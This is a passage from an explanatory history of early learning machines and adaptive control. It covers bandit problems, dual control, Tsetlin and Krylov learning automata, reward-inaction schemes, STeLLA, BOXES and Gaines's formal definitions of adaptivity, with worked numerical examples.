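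These aims conflict even when there are only two presses. Suppose one button is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. The other button's probability is unknown, with every value assumed equally likely, so its expected reward on the first press is 0.5. Pressing the known button twice gives an average total reward of 1.10.

Suppose the agent tries the unknown button first. Half the time it flashes, the expected reward of another press rises to 2/3, and the agent presses it again. The other half of the time it stays dark, its expected reward falls to 1/3, and the agent goes to the known button. The total is

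0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

The first press gives up 0.05 in immediate reward, but the information it provides raises the expected reward of the second press from 0.55 to about 0.608, which more than makes up for the loss. The agent needs no separate preference for novelty, because the sum of rewards already includes the value of exploring.

This gain exists only because the agent can see the first result before choosing the second press. If it had to fix both presses in advance, pressing the unknown button and then the known one would earn 1.05, and pressing the known button twice would be best. Bellman and Kalaba stressed this difference between choosing stage by stage and choosing everything at the outset. The two are equivalent when outcomes are certain.

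Exploring is worth more when more time remains to use what it reveals. With one press left, the unknown button is worth trying only if the known one gives less than 0.5. With two presses left, the threshold rises to 5/9, or about 0.556, and with three it rises to 13/22, or about 0.591.

A small change to the problem shows how this agent differs from one that is merely conditioned by rewards. Suppose the agent knows that the first flash pays nothing but still shows how the button behaves. The maximiser now has even more reason to try the unknown button first, because the test sacrifices no reward. Its expected total is 0.608, against 0.55 for starting with the known button. An unpaid flash gives the maximiser exactly as much evidence as a paid one, but it does not strengthen the response in Bush and Mosteller's model if only paid flashes count as rewards there.

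An agent that maximises expected reward may still fail to find the better button. If the unknown button gives a reward 0.9 of the time, it stays dark on the first press one time in ten, and the agent then leaves it. With more presses to come the agent might persist for longer, but once it switches to the known button it has no reason to return, since pressing that button gives no information about the other. Robbins's forced trials would eventually correct the mistake, but they forgo reward, and a discounting agent may reasonably refuse them because the correction can come too late to matter. The figure of 1.108 is also an average over the prior. If the unknown button gives a reward only 0.3 of the time, trying it first earns 0.775 instead of 1.10.

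Feldbaum (1961), in *Theory of dual control*, turned to more typical control problems and worked out one system that keeps a plant's output steady and another that searches for the minimum of a parabolic output. Feldbaum (1962), in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, let the plant's properties change at random. The optimal controller then has to gather new information as what it learned earlier goes out of date, so even an action it has tested thoroughly may be worth testing again.

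### The cost of an exact answer

In principle, a designer can use the Bellman equation to work out how to balance exploring against earning, but the number of belief states soon becomes unmanageable. With two unknown buttons, the agent's record consists of four counts, and after 100 presses there are 176,851 possible records, which a computer can handle. With ten unknown buttons, there are twenty counts and about 5 × 10²¹ possible records, too many to store a value for each in a table.

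Physical systems are harder to handle, because their states usually vary continuously. Åström points out that if three numbers describe the state, the hyperstate is a probability distribution over three-dimensional space. The value function has to assign a value to every such distribution, and even storing that function is a major difficulty. Mukha and Kako add that the number of variables in Feldbaum's equations grows with the length of the control period, and that a formula for the integrals is available only near the end of that period. When Åström presented his survey in 1974, nobody had solved a realistic problem with these methods, and he wrote that the intense interest of the 1960s had ended in despair.

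Engineers therefore simplified the problem, for example by minimising the expected loss over the next step only. Take a system whose next output is −ay + bu plus noise, where y is the present output and u is the control action. The aim is to keep the output near zero. If a and b are known, the best action is u = (a/b)y. Suppose instead that the controller estimates both as 1, with a variance of 1 for b and uncorrelated errors in the two estimates. The one-step rule then halves the action, from y to y/2. Åström also calls this *cautious control*. Its drawback is that a weak action has little effect on the output, so the controller learns little about b from it.

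The other option is *certainty equivalence*, which means estimating the unknown quantities and then acting as if the estimates were correct. Åström recommended related regulators, which tune themselves while running, for industrial processes with constant but unknown parameters. One limitation he named is that they are not dual controls, since they learn from the results of their actions but never choose an action in order to learn from it. In the two-press problem, a certainty-equivalent agent would compare 0.5 with 0.55 and press the known button both times.

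## Automata in random environments, 1961 to 1974

In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin studied the problem of the unknown buttons for agents far simpler than Bellman's or Feldbaum's controllers. The simplest stores a single whole number from a short range. Tsetlin published *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961) and *Finite automata and models of simple forms of behaviour* (1963). According to Narendra and Thathachar's *Learning Automata* (1974), his work led to a great deal of research in the Soviet Union and elsewhere.

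A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of internal states. One function gives the action for each state, and another gives the next state from the present one and the latest reward or penalty. Tsetlin's random environment generalizes the two-button box. Each action has its own fixed probability of bringing a penalty, and otherwise brings a reward. The automaton starts with no information about these probabilities. Narendra and Thathachar compare it to a student who chooses among several answers while a teacher replies "right" or "wrong" partly at random. Even the correct answer sometimes gets the reply "wrong", though less often than the others, so the student cannot identify it from a single reply.

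### Better than chance

An automaton is *expedient* in a given environment if its long-run average penalty is lower than that of an agent that picks every action with equal probability. In the two-button box, an agent that presses left 51% of the time earns 0.604 rewards per press on average, compared with 0.6 for random pressing, which is enough to make it expedient.

Expediency is a minimal standard because random pressing needs no memory and does not use the reward light. If an agent does no better than random pressing, there is no reason to think that rewards have improved its behaviour. Doing better in one box is not enough, since an agent that always presses left will do so if left is the better button, without using the light. Expediency tests adaptation only when the agent has to beat random pressing in every box, whichever button is better.

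### A counter for a memory

For two buttons, Tsetlin's automaton has 2N states, N for each button, and it presses the button its current state belongs to. Each button's states are numbered by depth from 1 to N. A reward moves the automaton one step deeper, or leaves it in place if it is already at depth N. A penalty moves it one step back, or from depth 1 to depth 1 of the other button. With N = 1, it keeps pressing the same button after a reward and switches after a penalty, which is the rule Robbins had examined for two coins. With N = 3, an automaton at depth 3 needs at least three penalties before it switches.

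Its long-run behaviour follows from counting steps. Let c be the penalty probability of a button, and let k = (1 − c)/c be the ratio of its rewards to its penalties. The automaton moves only one step at a time, so over a long run it must pass from depth 1 to depth 2 as often as it comes back. A step deeper takes a reward and a step back takes a penalty, so it must make k times as many presses at depth 2 as at depth 1, k times as many at depth 3 as at depth 2, and so on. It must also switch from left to right as often as from right to left, and every switch takes a penalty at depth 1. The numbers of presses at depth 1 of the two buttons are therefore in proportion to 1/c. Adding up the depths makes each button's share of all presses proportional to

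(1/c)(1 + k + k² + … + k^(N−1)).

In the two-button box, left has c = 0.2 and k = 4, and right has c = 0.6 and k = 2/3. With N = 1, the quantities for left and right are 5 and 5/3, so the automaton presses left 75% of the time. With N = 3, they are 5 × 21 = 105 and 5/3 × 19/9 ≈ 3.5, so it presses left about 97% of the time. The average reward per press rises from 0.7 to 0.787, close to the maximum of 0.8.

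The automaton does not represent that maximum. Its counter does not estimate either button's odds, and a reward only moves the counter by one step or leaves it at its limit. Reward here causes changes in the agent, as it did for Bush and Mosteller. Tsetlin's approach adds a way to calculate how much reward those changes will earn. In *The Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo (2018) built a pattern recogniser from teams of such automata, each of which includes one feature of the input in a logical rule or excludes it.

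### Two bad buttons

If left gives a reward with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.2, left is still twice as good, but k is below 1 for both buttons (2/3 and 1/4), so each further depth adds less to the sum than the one before. However large N is, the sum stays below 3 for left and below 4/3 for right. Dividing these limits by c gives 5 and 5/3, so left's share rises towards 75% and never passes it. Both buttons give more penalties than rewards, so the automaton keeps falling back to the point where it switches and makes little use of its deeper states.

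| Memory depth N | Tsetlin, rewards 0.8 and 0.4 | Tsetlin, rewards 0.4 and 0.2 | Krylov, rewards 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 97% | 68% | 71% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 72% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 74.7% | 98% |

(The percentages are the better button's share of presses.)

An automaton is *asymptotically optimal* if its average reward approaches the maximum as N grows. Tsetlin's automaton has this property only if the better action brings a penalty at most half the time. In that case k is at least 1 and the better action's sum grows without limit, while the other action's sum stays bounded or grows more slowly. Granmo describes the automaton as learning the optimal action in stochastic environments, which is true only under this condition.

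Krylov removed the condition by making the response to a penalty random. His automaton responds to a reward as Tsetlin's does, but after a penalty it moves back only half the time and otherwise moves deeper, as if rewarded. Mackie (1980) points out in *Theory and application of learning automata* that a Krylov automaton is therefore equivalent to a Tsetlin automaton in an environment with every penalty probability halved. Half of a probability is never more than 0.5, so k is never below 1. In the example, the penalty probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.3 and 0.4, and the 75% ceiling no longer applies.

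The drawback is that the automaton can take a very long time to correct a mistake. If it starts at full depth on the worse button with N = 10, Tsetlin's version leaves that button after about 16 presses on average, and Krylov's after about 800. With N = 20, the averages are about 33 and 50,000.

Mackie built Tsetlin's and Krylov's automata from digital circuits, with up to 2,048 states for each action, and swapped the penalty probabilities of the two actions at intervals. With penalty probabilities of 15/16 and 1/16, Tsetlin's automaton began to move towards the other action after every swap. With 15/16 and 3/4, it stayed near the switching point and changed its action constantly. With 3/16 and 1/16, it kept the same action through the swaps, because either action was rewarded often enough to keep it from switching. Krylov's automaton also kept the same action through the swaps, even with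 penalty probabilities of 0 and 15/16.

### Updating the probabilities

In 1963 V. I. Varshavskii and I. P. Vorontsova proposed automata whose transition probabilities change with experience. They observed that such an automaton could work with fewer states than a deterministic one. K. S. Fu and his colleagues simplified the idea by updating the probability of each action directly. Narendra and Thathachar reserve the name *learning automaton* for agents of this kind and treat Tsetlin's automata as a special case.

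The earliest updating rule, the *linear reward-penalty* scheme, consists of Bush and Mosteller's two operators. So in the two-button box it chooses the left button 75% of the time on average, the same as a Tsetlin automaton with N = 1.

The *linear reward-inaction* scheme keeps the reward operator and drops the penalty operator, so a penalty changes nothing. Mathematical psychologists had considered it before I. J. Shapiro and Narendra arrived at it independently in the 1960s. If p is the probability of pressing left, a rewarded press on the left raises it by a(1 − p), and a rewarded press on the right lowers it by ap. The average change in the two-button box is therefore

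0.8p × a(1 − p) − 0.4(1 − p) × ap = 0.4a p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so there is no longer a resting point at 0.75 and p tends to rise toward 1. The factor 0.4 is the difference between the two reward probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the factor becomes 0.2 and p still tends to rise, but more slowly. This tendency does not depend on whether rewards outnumber penalties.

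The behavior of Varshavskii and Vorontsova's nonlinear scheme depends on the reward probabilities. A reward on the left or a penalty on the right raises p, the probability of choosing left, by ap(1 − p), and the other two outcomes lower it by the same amount. If the reward probabilities are 0.8 on the left and 0.4 on the right, p tends to rise at every value between 0 and 1. If they are 0.4 and 0.2, the average change is zero at p = 0.75, which is also the upper limit for Tsetlin's automaton.

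### Four standards of performance

Narendra and Thathachar give four definitions for judging such schemes. They write M(n) for the expected penalty on press n, given the agent's current probabilities. Pressing at random gives an expected penalty of M₀, which is 0.4 in the original two-button box. Always pressing left gives the lowest possible value, 0.2.

| Standard | Requirement | In the two-button box |
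|---|---|---|
| Expedient | The average of M(n) ends below M₀ | It ends below 0.4 |
| Absolutely expedient | In every fixed environment, M(n) falls on average at every press | It falls on average until the agent has settled on a button |
| ε-optimal | The designer can bring the final average within any distance ε of the minimum | It ends as close to 0.2 as the designer likes |
| Optimal | The average of M(n) ends at the minimum | It ends at exactly 0.2 |

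The linear reward-penalty scheme ends at 0.3, so it is only expedient. Reward-inaction is absolutely expedient and also ε-optimal, since the designer can get closer to the minimum by reducing the parameter *a*. Absolute expediency always implies ε-optimality, but nobody knew in 1974 whether the converse was true. None of the schemes in the survey was optimal, and Cem Ünsal's *Stochastic Learning Automata* reports that later researchers had not found a general scheme that guarantees optimality. Robbins's rule, which forces trials less and less often, does achieve the best long-run average, but it needs totals that grow for as long as the agent runs. These automata store only one probability for each action.

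S. Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar worked out exactly which updating rules are absolutely expedient. After each press, the probabilities of all the unpressed buttons must change by the same factor. That factor may depend on the current probabilities and on whether the press brought a reward or a penalty, but not on which button the agent pressed.

Their condition shows what is wrong with the reward-penalty scheme. Take an agent that presses left with probability p = 0.99. If it presses right and gets a penalty, left's probability goes up by some factor, at most about 1.01, because no probability exceeds 1. If it presses left and gets a penalty, the condition requires right's probability of 0.01 to go up by the same factor, to at most about 0.0101, so p falls no lower than about 0.9899. Under the reward-penalty scheme with a = 0.1, the same penalty lowers p to 0.891.

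### Settling on the wrong button

Under reward-inaction, an agent with p = 1 presses left forever, and an agent with p = 0 presses right forever. At p = 0, the agent never tries left, so it never gets a reward there that would raise p. A lucky run of early flashes on the right can bring p so close to 0 that the agent never recovers.

M. Frank Norman found a way to bound the chance of this. For the two-button box with p starting at 0.5, his method puts the chance of settling on the right button between 17% and 22% when a = 0.5, and between 0.03% and 0.2% when a = 0.1. Smaller steps are safer because each flash has less effect, but they slow the agent down. Based on the average change, p needs about 115 presses to climb from 0.5 to 0.99 when a = 0.1, and about 1,150 when a = 0.01. Narendra and Thathachar call this the classical problem of speed versus accuracy.

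Several researchers had overlooked the danger, and Shapiro and Narendra had originally reported that reward-inaction was optimal. The argument was that the average of p must approach 1 because it rises at every press and cannot exceed 1. But this shows only that the average approaches some limit. If 999 agents in a thousand end at p = 1 and one ends at p = 0, the average rises to 0.999, not 1. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (2026) has a similar gap. It proves that the average motion of its scheme converges but leaves open whether random fluctuations can carry the scheme to an equilibrium that the average motion leads away from.

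An agent using the reward-penalty scheme never settles on one action, so it cannot get stuck on the wrong one, and where it starts makes no difference in the long run. B. Chandrasekaran and D. W. C. Shen found that the scheme works satisfactorily when the odds change slowly enough, whereas an ε-optimal scheme tends to lock on to one action. To prevent this, Narendra and Thathachar suggest resetting the action probabilities at regular intervals or keeping them a little short of 0 and 1. The ranking of the four standards therefore holds for a fixed environment, and a scheme that meets a higher standard there can do worse in a changing one.

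### When actions change the odds

The model usually assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the odds, even when the odds vary with time. This excludes the problems Bellman had solved, in which an action can be worth taking because of the situation it leads to. In the earlier example with states A and B, a Tsetlin automaton would treat the move from A to B as a failure if a reward of 0 counts as a penalty.

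The assumption also fails when the environment contains another learner, because each learner's odds of reward shift as the other adapts. Krylov and Tsetlin studied games between automata in which each player's reward depends on both players' actions. Neither automaton observes the other's choices or has any information about the game. R. Viswanathan and Narendra studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They showed that if such a game has a single *saddle point*, a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing alone, ε-optimal schemes can come as close as desired to the result that von Neumann's theory gives for players who know the whole game.

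Telephone networks were an early application of learning automata. Mackie uses them as an example of an environment that the agent's actions change, since the lines available for a call depend on how the exchange routed earlier calls. In such an environment there may be no single best action, so the agent may need to find the best way to divide its choices among several actions.

Suppose an exchange has two routes. If the first carries a share p of the calls, each call on it fails with probability p, while calls on the second fail half the time whatever the load. The overall failure rate is

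p² + 0.5(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.25, where 43.75% of calls fail. Under reward-inaction, the average change in p is zero where the two routes fail equally often, at p = 0.5, and with these numbers the reward-penalty scheme has its resting point there too. Half of all calls then fail, just as they would if the exchange chose routes at random, so neither scheme is even expedient. Mackie found more generally that neither converges to the optimum in environments of this type. Both schemes respond to how often each route fails, whereas the best division depends on how many more calls would fail if the exchange sent slightly more traffic by one route.

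## Machines given only patterns, actions and a reward signal, 1963 to 1969

Tsetlin's automata received no observations, so they could not tell one situation from another. Three programs from the 1960s worked in environments where the right action depended on the situation and each action could change the situation. STeLLA learned to steer a simulated car, James Doran's automaton sought out situations with high scores, and BOXES balanced a pole on a cart.

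John Andreae began STeLLA, short for Standard Telecommunication Laboratories' "learning automaton", in 1961 at the laboratories in Harlow, England. It was originally going to be a mechanical tortoise. Peter Joyce built much of it from post-office relays, so many that they had to stand apart from the tortoise and control it remotely. In an account reproduced in *1962-6*, an online history of the machine, Andreae says the tortoise was abandoned because the relays were unreliable. Andreae and Gaines wrote at the time that a physical machine could only "remind us of what we had once thought interesting". They instead simulated both STeLLA and its environments on general-purpose computers.

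### Paths that end in reward

STeLLA repeatedly receives a pattern of lights and performs an action, which is sometimes followed by a reward. At first it has no information about where rewards come from, so it acts at random. Gaines and Andreae argued that only random action guarantees an eventual reward, if every state can be reached from every other. Rules that restrict the choice of actions can trap the machine in a cycle that never includes the reward.

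When a reward arrives, STeLLA stores the last pattern with the action it took, and connects this pair to the reward. The next time that pattern appears, STeLLA repeats the action. It also stores the pattern and action that came just before, and connects them to the first pair. This builds a path backwards from the reward, one step at a time. It implements Minsky's suggestion that a machine could treat reaching a promising situation as a success in itself.

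Bellman's method also works backwards from the goal, but it covers every state that could lead there, including many that the controller will never visit. STeLLA stores only steps that it has taken.

A machine that only followed stored connections could go round in circles, so STeLLA needs a measure of how close it is to a reward. Each connection has a weight, which is an estimate of the probability that the step will succeed. Multiplying the weights along the path from a pair to the reward gives that pair's *expectation*, the estimated probability of reaching the reward from it. For example, if a path runs through three pairs to the reward and its connections have weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, in that order, the pairs have expectations of 0.36, 0.72 and 0.9.

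A step counts as a success only if it brings a reward or raises the expectation. A step's weight goes up with repeated success and down with repeated failure. This rules out loops, because the expectation can't rise at every step and still be the same when the machine returns to its starting point.

The weight combines two facts about a connection: how often the step leads to the expected pattern, and how often it raises the expectation when it does. Andreae and Gaines would have preferred to store them separately, but they designed STeLLA for limited storage. The machine therefore can't distinguish a step that always leads to the expected pattern but seldom raises the expectation from one that seldom leads there but always raises the expectation when it does. They described the single weight as a compromise between the main goal of getting rewards and the sub-goal of understanding the environment.

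Andreae later compared the calculation to liquid flowing through pipes. Liquid enters the network at each rewarded action and flows backwards through the connections, with more passing through the stronger ones. At any pattern, STeLLA chooses the action that receives the strongest flow. Some versions of the task also had a red punishment light, and a punished action acted as a drain.

### When two patterns count as the same

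Ten lights can form 1,024 patterns, and a machine that acted only on exact matches would have to learn about each one separately. STeLLA therefore also uses the action stored for a pattern when the present pattern is similar enough to it. Andreae and Gaines first illustrated this with a fixed rule that treats two patterns as similar if they differ in fewer than four lights, so 1010010111 is similar to 0010011110, which differs from it in three places, but not to 1101001011, which differs in six.

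STeLLA's own rule gives every light in a stored pattern a separate weight. The machine adds up the weights of the lights that differ and accepts the match if the sum is below a threshold. If the action succeeds, the machine lowers the weights of those lights, so differences in them count less in later matches. If the action fails, it raises them. All the weights start high enough to prevent any generalisation and gradually fall, so the machine begins testing looser matches only after a short period.

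Since success means a reward or a rise in expectation, the reward signal also influences which situations the machine treats as the same. A light that is irrelevant to the route to reward can end up with a weight of zero, even if it reflects a real feature of the environment.

### A substitute for the environment

STeLLA has a *predictor* for cases where the present pattern does not match any of the stored paths. The predictor estimates what pattern would follow a given action, and it learns from every step, whether or not there is a reward. The machine can use it to look several steps ahead for a pattern on a stored path. If the predictions become unreliable before the machine finds one, it goes back to acting at random.

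The predictor forecasts the pattern of lights but not the reward light, so STeLLA keeps its knowledge of how the environment behaves partly separate from its knowledge of where the rewards are. Andreae and Gaines thought this separation probably reflected their own inability to handle complex adaptive machines, though it simplified the design.

They also ran simulations in which the predictor replaced the environment. The machine could then explore paths it had never tried and check or modify those it had stored. In their "less cautious moments" they called this "dreaming". If the lights were unreliable, the machine might even use the predicted pattern instead of the one it received, like a driver relying on memory of a familiar road in poor visibility. By 1966 Andreae was working on an internal environment that STeLLA could use as a notebook or for a kind of conversation. He returned to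 internal interaction in work with P. M. Cashin, as the title *A Learning Machine with Monologue* (Andreae and Cashin, 1968) indicates.

### Steering a car

Gaines and Andreae tested STeLLA on a simulated car travelling at 30 miles an hour down a straight road 40 feet wide. Five times a second, the machine could turn the wheel left or right, or centre it. It observed a pattern of ten binary digits, five for the car's position across the road and five for its angle. Random skids and the slope of the road surface disturbed the steering, and a car that hit the edge bounced back at an angle of 9 degrees.

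The reward signal was 1 when the car was within 5 feet of the centre of the road and within 11 degrees of straight, and 0 otherwise. This signal was the machine's only information about the goal. The machine also received digits for the car's position and angle, with no indication of what they meant.

Acting at random, the car took an average of about 40 actions, or 8 seconds, to earn its first reward, though this varied widely. In another run, after some 770 actions, or about two and a half minutes of driving, the machine used its predictor for one decision and then took the next 30 from its stored paths. Those 30 decisions used only eight stored pairs, one of which supplied 16 of the last 17 actions. This shows that a few generalised rules could control the car for a while, but it is only one trajectory, and Gaines and Andreae gave no average for the trained machine to compare with the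 random one.

The designers also helped STeLLA through its observations, encoding position and angle in a Gray code, a numbering in which neighbouring values differ by one digit, so that similar situations would produce similar patterns. STeLLA's method of generalising depends on this similarity. The designers noted that the machine would reject a bad coding, but that a good one made its task easier.

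At the congress where they presented the work, P. H. Hammond accepted that STeLLA was a good solution to the steering problem as stated, but objected that engineers would simplify the problem wherever they could, for example by putting guides along the road, to avoid the extra complexity and storage of a versatile controller. Gaines answered that learning machines would become commercially viable as general-purpose components, with inputs, outputs and a channel for reward. An engineer would choose what the component observed, when to reward it and what it practised on, rather than design the control policy. In his experiments with simulated machines and human operators, some control policies were impossible to learn directly but quick to learn through a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Gaines later developed formal definitions of adaptation that take such training into account.

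STeLLA's main limitation was that it chose each action from the latest pattern alone. This was enough for the car, because its current position and angle gave the machine all the information it needed. Andreae's example of a task where it fails is learning to say "two times two equals four" and "three times two equals six". When the machine reaches "equals", it has no record of the earlier words, so it can't choose between "four" and "six". His next machine, PURR-PUSS, based its actions on more of the recent past and sought novelty as well as reward. Towards Data Science reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, later discussed how little known Andreae's work was.

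### The observer's world and the automaton's

In 1968 James Doran described a "pleasure-seeking automaton" and distinguished between its environment as an outside observer sees it and as the automaton perceives it. The two can differ even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose two places in an enclosure look the same to the automaton, but a step forward leads to a wall in one and to open floor in the other. The observer sees two states, each with a predictable outcome, while the automaton perceives one state in which the same action has different results.

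STeLLA's car had this problem too. Each pattern covered a range of exact positions and angles, so the odds of the next pattern depended on details the machine could not observe. Doran made the difference between the environment's exact state and the machine's observations part of his model.

Doran's automaton also had a different kind of reward. Every situation had a desirability score, which the automaton could not alter, so the only way to improve its score was to get into a better situation. To illustrate, suppose that the score of each square in an enclosure of 10 by 10 squares is

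50 − (distance + 3 × wall).

Here "distance" is the number of steps to a goal square, and "wall" is the number of walls next to the automaton. Getting away from one wall is therefore worth as much as moving three steps closer to the goal. For example, the score is 36 at a distance of 8 with two adjacent walls. Reducing either the distance to 5 or the number of adjacent walls to one raises the score to 39.

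Doran's graded score is more informative than STeLLA's reward light. The light gives the same signal to a car 6 feet from the centre of the road as to one 18 feet away, so STeLLA has to build its own measure of progress from stored paths. Doran's score shows immediately whether a move was an improvement.

The automaton still has to decide when to explore and when to plan. Planning uses what it has learned about its actions to reach a desirable situation, while exploring may reveal better situations or better routes. Even when its score is high, an automaton that knows only the scores of places it has visited cannot tell whether there is a better place elsewhere. Always moving to the best neighbouring square may not work either, since the route to a better place can lead through worse ones.

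### BOXES

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers's 1968 program BOXES had to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track by pushing the cart left or right. A trial ended when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. *BOXES*, a page from the University of New South Wales, describes the method as one of the first examples of reinforcement learning.

The state of the system consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Michie and Chambers divided each of these four quantities into a few ranges, and each combination of ranges formed a "box", giving 225 boxes in all. The program received only the current box as input, and it kept a separate record for each box of how pushing left and pushing right had turned out. With two possible actions in each box, there are 2²²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, complete policies, far too many to test one by one. BOXES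 instead treated the problem as 225 small decisions that it could improve at the same time.

The score for a decision, its lifetime, was the time from that decision to the end of the trial. Suppose the program pushes left in box A after 2 seconds and right in box B after 9 seconds, and the pole falls after 10. The program adds a lifetime of 8 seconds to its record for left in box A and 1 second to its record for right in box B. The program's basic rule was to choose the action with the longer average lifetime in the current box.

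By itself this rule could abandon a good action after one unlucky trial, just as someone who follows the averages can abandon the better button in the two-button box. Michie and Chambers therefore added a target lifetime, based on how well the program had been doing overall. The value of an action was

(total lifetime + K × target)/(number of uses + K),

where K determines how much the target counts. Suppose left has a total lifetime of 40 seconds from four uses and right has 6 seconds from one. The averages are 10 and 6, so the basic rule chooses left. With a target of 15 seconds and K = 2, however, left is worth 70/6 ≈ 11.7 and right 36/3 = 12, so the program tries right again. As an action accumulates uses, the target matters less. Old results also faded from the records, which allowed the averages to reflect recent trials.

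This fading matters because each box's results depend on what the other boxes do. A bad push in one box can follow a good push in another, and both then get short lifetimes. When the box with the bad push improves, the other appears to improve too, even though its action hasn't changed. Each box is in the same position as one of Krylov and Tsetlin's automata in a game with another.

BOXES took hundreds of trials to learn to balance the pole. The UNSW page presents a simplified version that needs fewer. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used the same task to compare BOXES with a learner that predicts failure.

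### Where the reward comes from

| Program | What scores behaviour | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| STeLLA | A signal that is 1 in the desired region and 0 elsewhere | A pattern of binary features |
| Doran's automaton | A desirability score for each situation | Its own perception of the environment, which can differ from the observer's |
| BOXES | The end of a trial, converted into a lifetime for each decision | The number of the present box |

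In STeLLA and BOXES, reward changes stored estimates of how successful each action will be, and the program chooses an action by comparing them. STeLLA estimates the chance of reaching a reward, and BOXES estimates the time left before failure. In Bush and Mosteller's model, by contrast, reward directly changes the probability of a response.

The two programs would respond differently if the designer changed the goal. Suppose the desired region in the steering task moved from the centre of the road to the left side. STeLLA's old paths would no longer lead to reward and their weights would fall, but its predictor would remain accurate because the car would respond to the wheel as before. BOXES has no predictor. If the designer made a trial end whenever the cart entered the left half of the track, many of the stored lifetimes would be wrong, and BOXES would have to correct them through further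 trials.

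## What counts as adaptive, and what no finite machine can do, 1962 to 1975

By the early 1960s control engineers called so many machines "adaptive" that the word had almost stopped being useful. Gaines (1971), in *The Human Adaptive Controller*, quotes a panel speaker who expected 500 people to give 500 different definitions of an adaptive system, and perhaps another 500 if asked again the next day.

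Part of the trouble is the earlier puzzle about fixed and changing policies, which makes every agent adaptive under some description. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article that sets out Gaines's theory, gives the example of a simple servo. Such a servo might turn a shaft to a required angle by applying a voltage that depends on how far off the shaft is. It keeps changing its policy if we count each fixed voltage as a policy, but not if we count the whole rule for setting the voltage as one.

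The servo still differs from a person doing the same job. Reversing the sign of the error signal makes the servo push the wrong way and oscillate, whereas a person responds by reversing their movements in less than half a second. The article calls an agent *closed-loop adaptive* if, like the person, it chooses its policy by measuring how well its present and past policies have worked. An *open-loop adaptive* agent chooses its policy from what it detects about the environment, without checking how well the policy works.

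### Adaptive to what?

In his 1963 paper "On the Definition of Adaptivity", Lotfi Zadeh accepted that all systems are adaptive and asked what they are adaptive to, and to what extent. He defined an agent as adaptive with respect to a set of environments and a criterion of acceptability if it performs acceptably in every environment in the set.

Suppose an agent may face either the two-button box or its mirror image, in which the right button is better, and its performance is acceptable if it averages at least 0.65 rewards a press in the long run. Always pressing left fails because it earns only 0.4 in the mirror image. Random pressing also fails because it earns 0.6 in both boxes. The rule that repeats a press after a flash and switches buttons otherwise earns 0.7 in both, so it is adaptive. Random pressing also becomes adaptive if the criterion is lowered to 0.6, and always pressing left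 does if it is lowered to 0.4.

In *Memory Systems Study*, a report on work at the University of Arizona in 1962 and 1963, Peterson, DeVries and Melsa objected that this makes "adaptive" a synonym for "successful". They doubted that any definition based only on outward behaviour could work, since the designer's intentions seemed to be part of what "adaptive" means. They began instead by dividing a control system into the part the designer has to take as given and the part the designer can organise.

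Gaines agreed with Zadeh that adaptivity is relative, and treated it as a relation between an agent, an environment and a purpose assigned by the designer or an observer. He objected that Zadeh had left out change over time. An agent that performs well from the start and never changes passes Zadeh's test, whereas learning usually means performing badly at first and better later. Gaines found the same gap in Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 book *Analytical Biology*, which Ashby had restated in terms of sets. In Ashby's version, a disturbance d puts the environment into a condition φ(d), and the agent responds with μ(d). The agent is goal-directed if φ(d) and μ(d) together produce a satisfactory outcome for every d. Its response depends only on the present disturbance, not on its experience.

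### Tasks as inputs

To take experience into account, Gaines divided the interaction between agent and environment into *tasks*, segments after which one can say whether the agent performed satisfactorily. In one example, the agent has to make the output of a mechanical system follow a changing signal for a fixed time, and the agent performs satisfactorily if its root-mean-square error stays below a chosen limit. Playing the signal again repeats the task. For the two-button box, a task could consist of 100 presses during which the left button is better, and 70 flashes could count as satisfactory.

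Gaines then treated each task as a single input to the agent. If the agent is deterministic, the task t and the agent's state s at the start determine the agent's state at the end, σ(s, t), and whether its performance was satisfactory. This defines what Gaines called the *adaption-automaton*, whose inputs are tasks and whose only outputs are "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". Its states contain just enough information to predict the agent's success on any sequence of tasks, so two internal conditions that always lead to the same results count as one state.

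The definitions of adaptive behaviour then become sets of states. Here T is the set of tasks that the agent may face.

| The agent is | if |
|---|---|
| Adapted to task t | it performs t satisfactorily now and on every further repetition |
| Potentially adaptive to T | enough repetitions of any one task in T would leave it adapted to that task |
| Compatibly adaptive to T | it remains potentially adaptive to T after any sequence of tasks from T |
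| Jointly adaptive to T | it is compatibly adaptive, and repeating any one task eventually leaves it adapted to all of them, in whatever order they come |

If A(t) is the set of states adapted to t, the two middle definitions are

P(T) = {s : for every t in T there is an N such that σ(s, tᴺ) is in A(t)}

C(T) = {s : σ(s, u) is in P(T) for every sequence u of tasks from T},

where tᴺ means N repetitions of t. Every compatibly adaptive state is also potentially adaptive, because the sequence u can be empty. The encyclopaedia article illustrates potential adaptation with a shoe that adapts itself to the shape of a foot. A new shoe can mould itself to any of several feet, but once it has done so it may no longer fit the others.

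### Two machines with three states

A small example shows the difference. An agent has three states, x, a and b, and faces two tasks. It performs task 1 well only in state a, and task 2 well only in state b. It starts in x, where task 1 moves it to a and task 2 moves it to b. In the first version, the agent then stays in whichever state it entered, even if the task changes. In the second, task 1 always moves it to a and task 2 always moves it to b, whatever state it is in.

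| Present state | First machine, task 1 | First machine, task 2 | Second machine, task 1 | Second machine, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | fails, goes to a | fails, goes to b | fails, goes to a | fails, goes to b |
| a | succeeds, stays | fails, stays | succeeds, stays | fails, goes to b |
| b | fails, stays | succeeds, stays | fails, goes to a | succeeds, stays |

In state x, the first machine is potentially adaptive to both tasks, because it fails once and then always succeeds when either task is repeated. But a single round of task 1 traps it in state a, where it always fails task 2, so it is not compatibly adaptive. The second machine is compatibly adaptive in all three states, because it always corrects itself after one failure.

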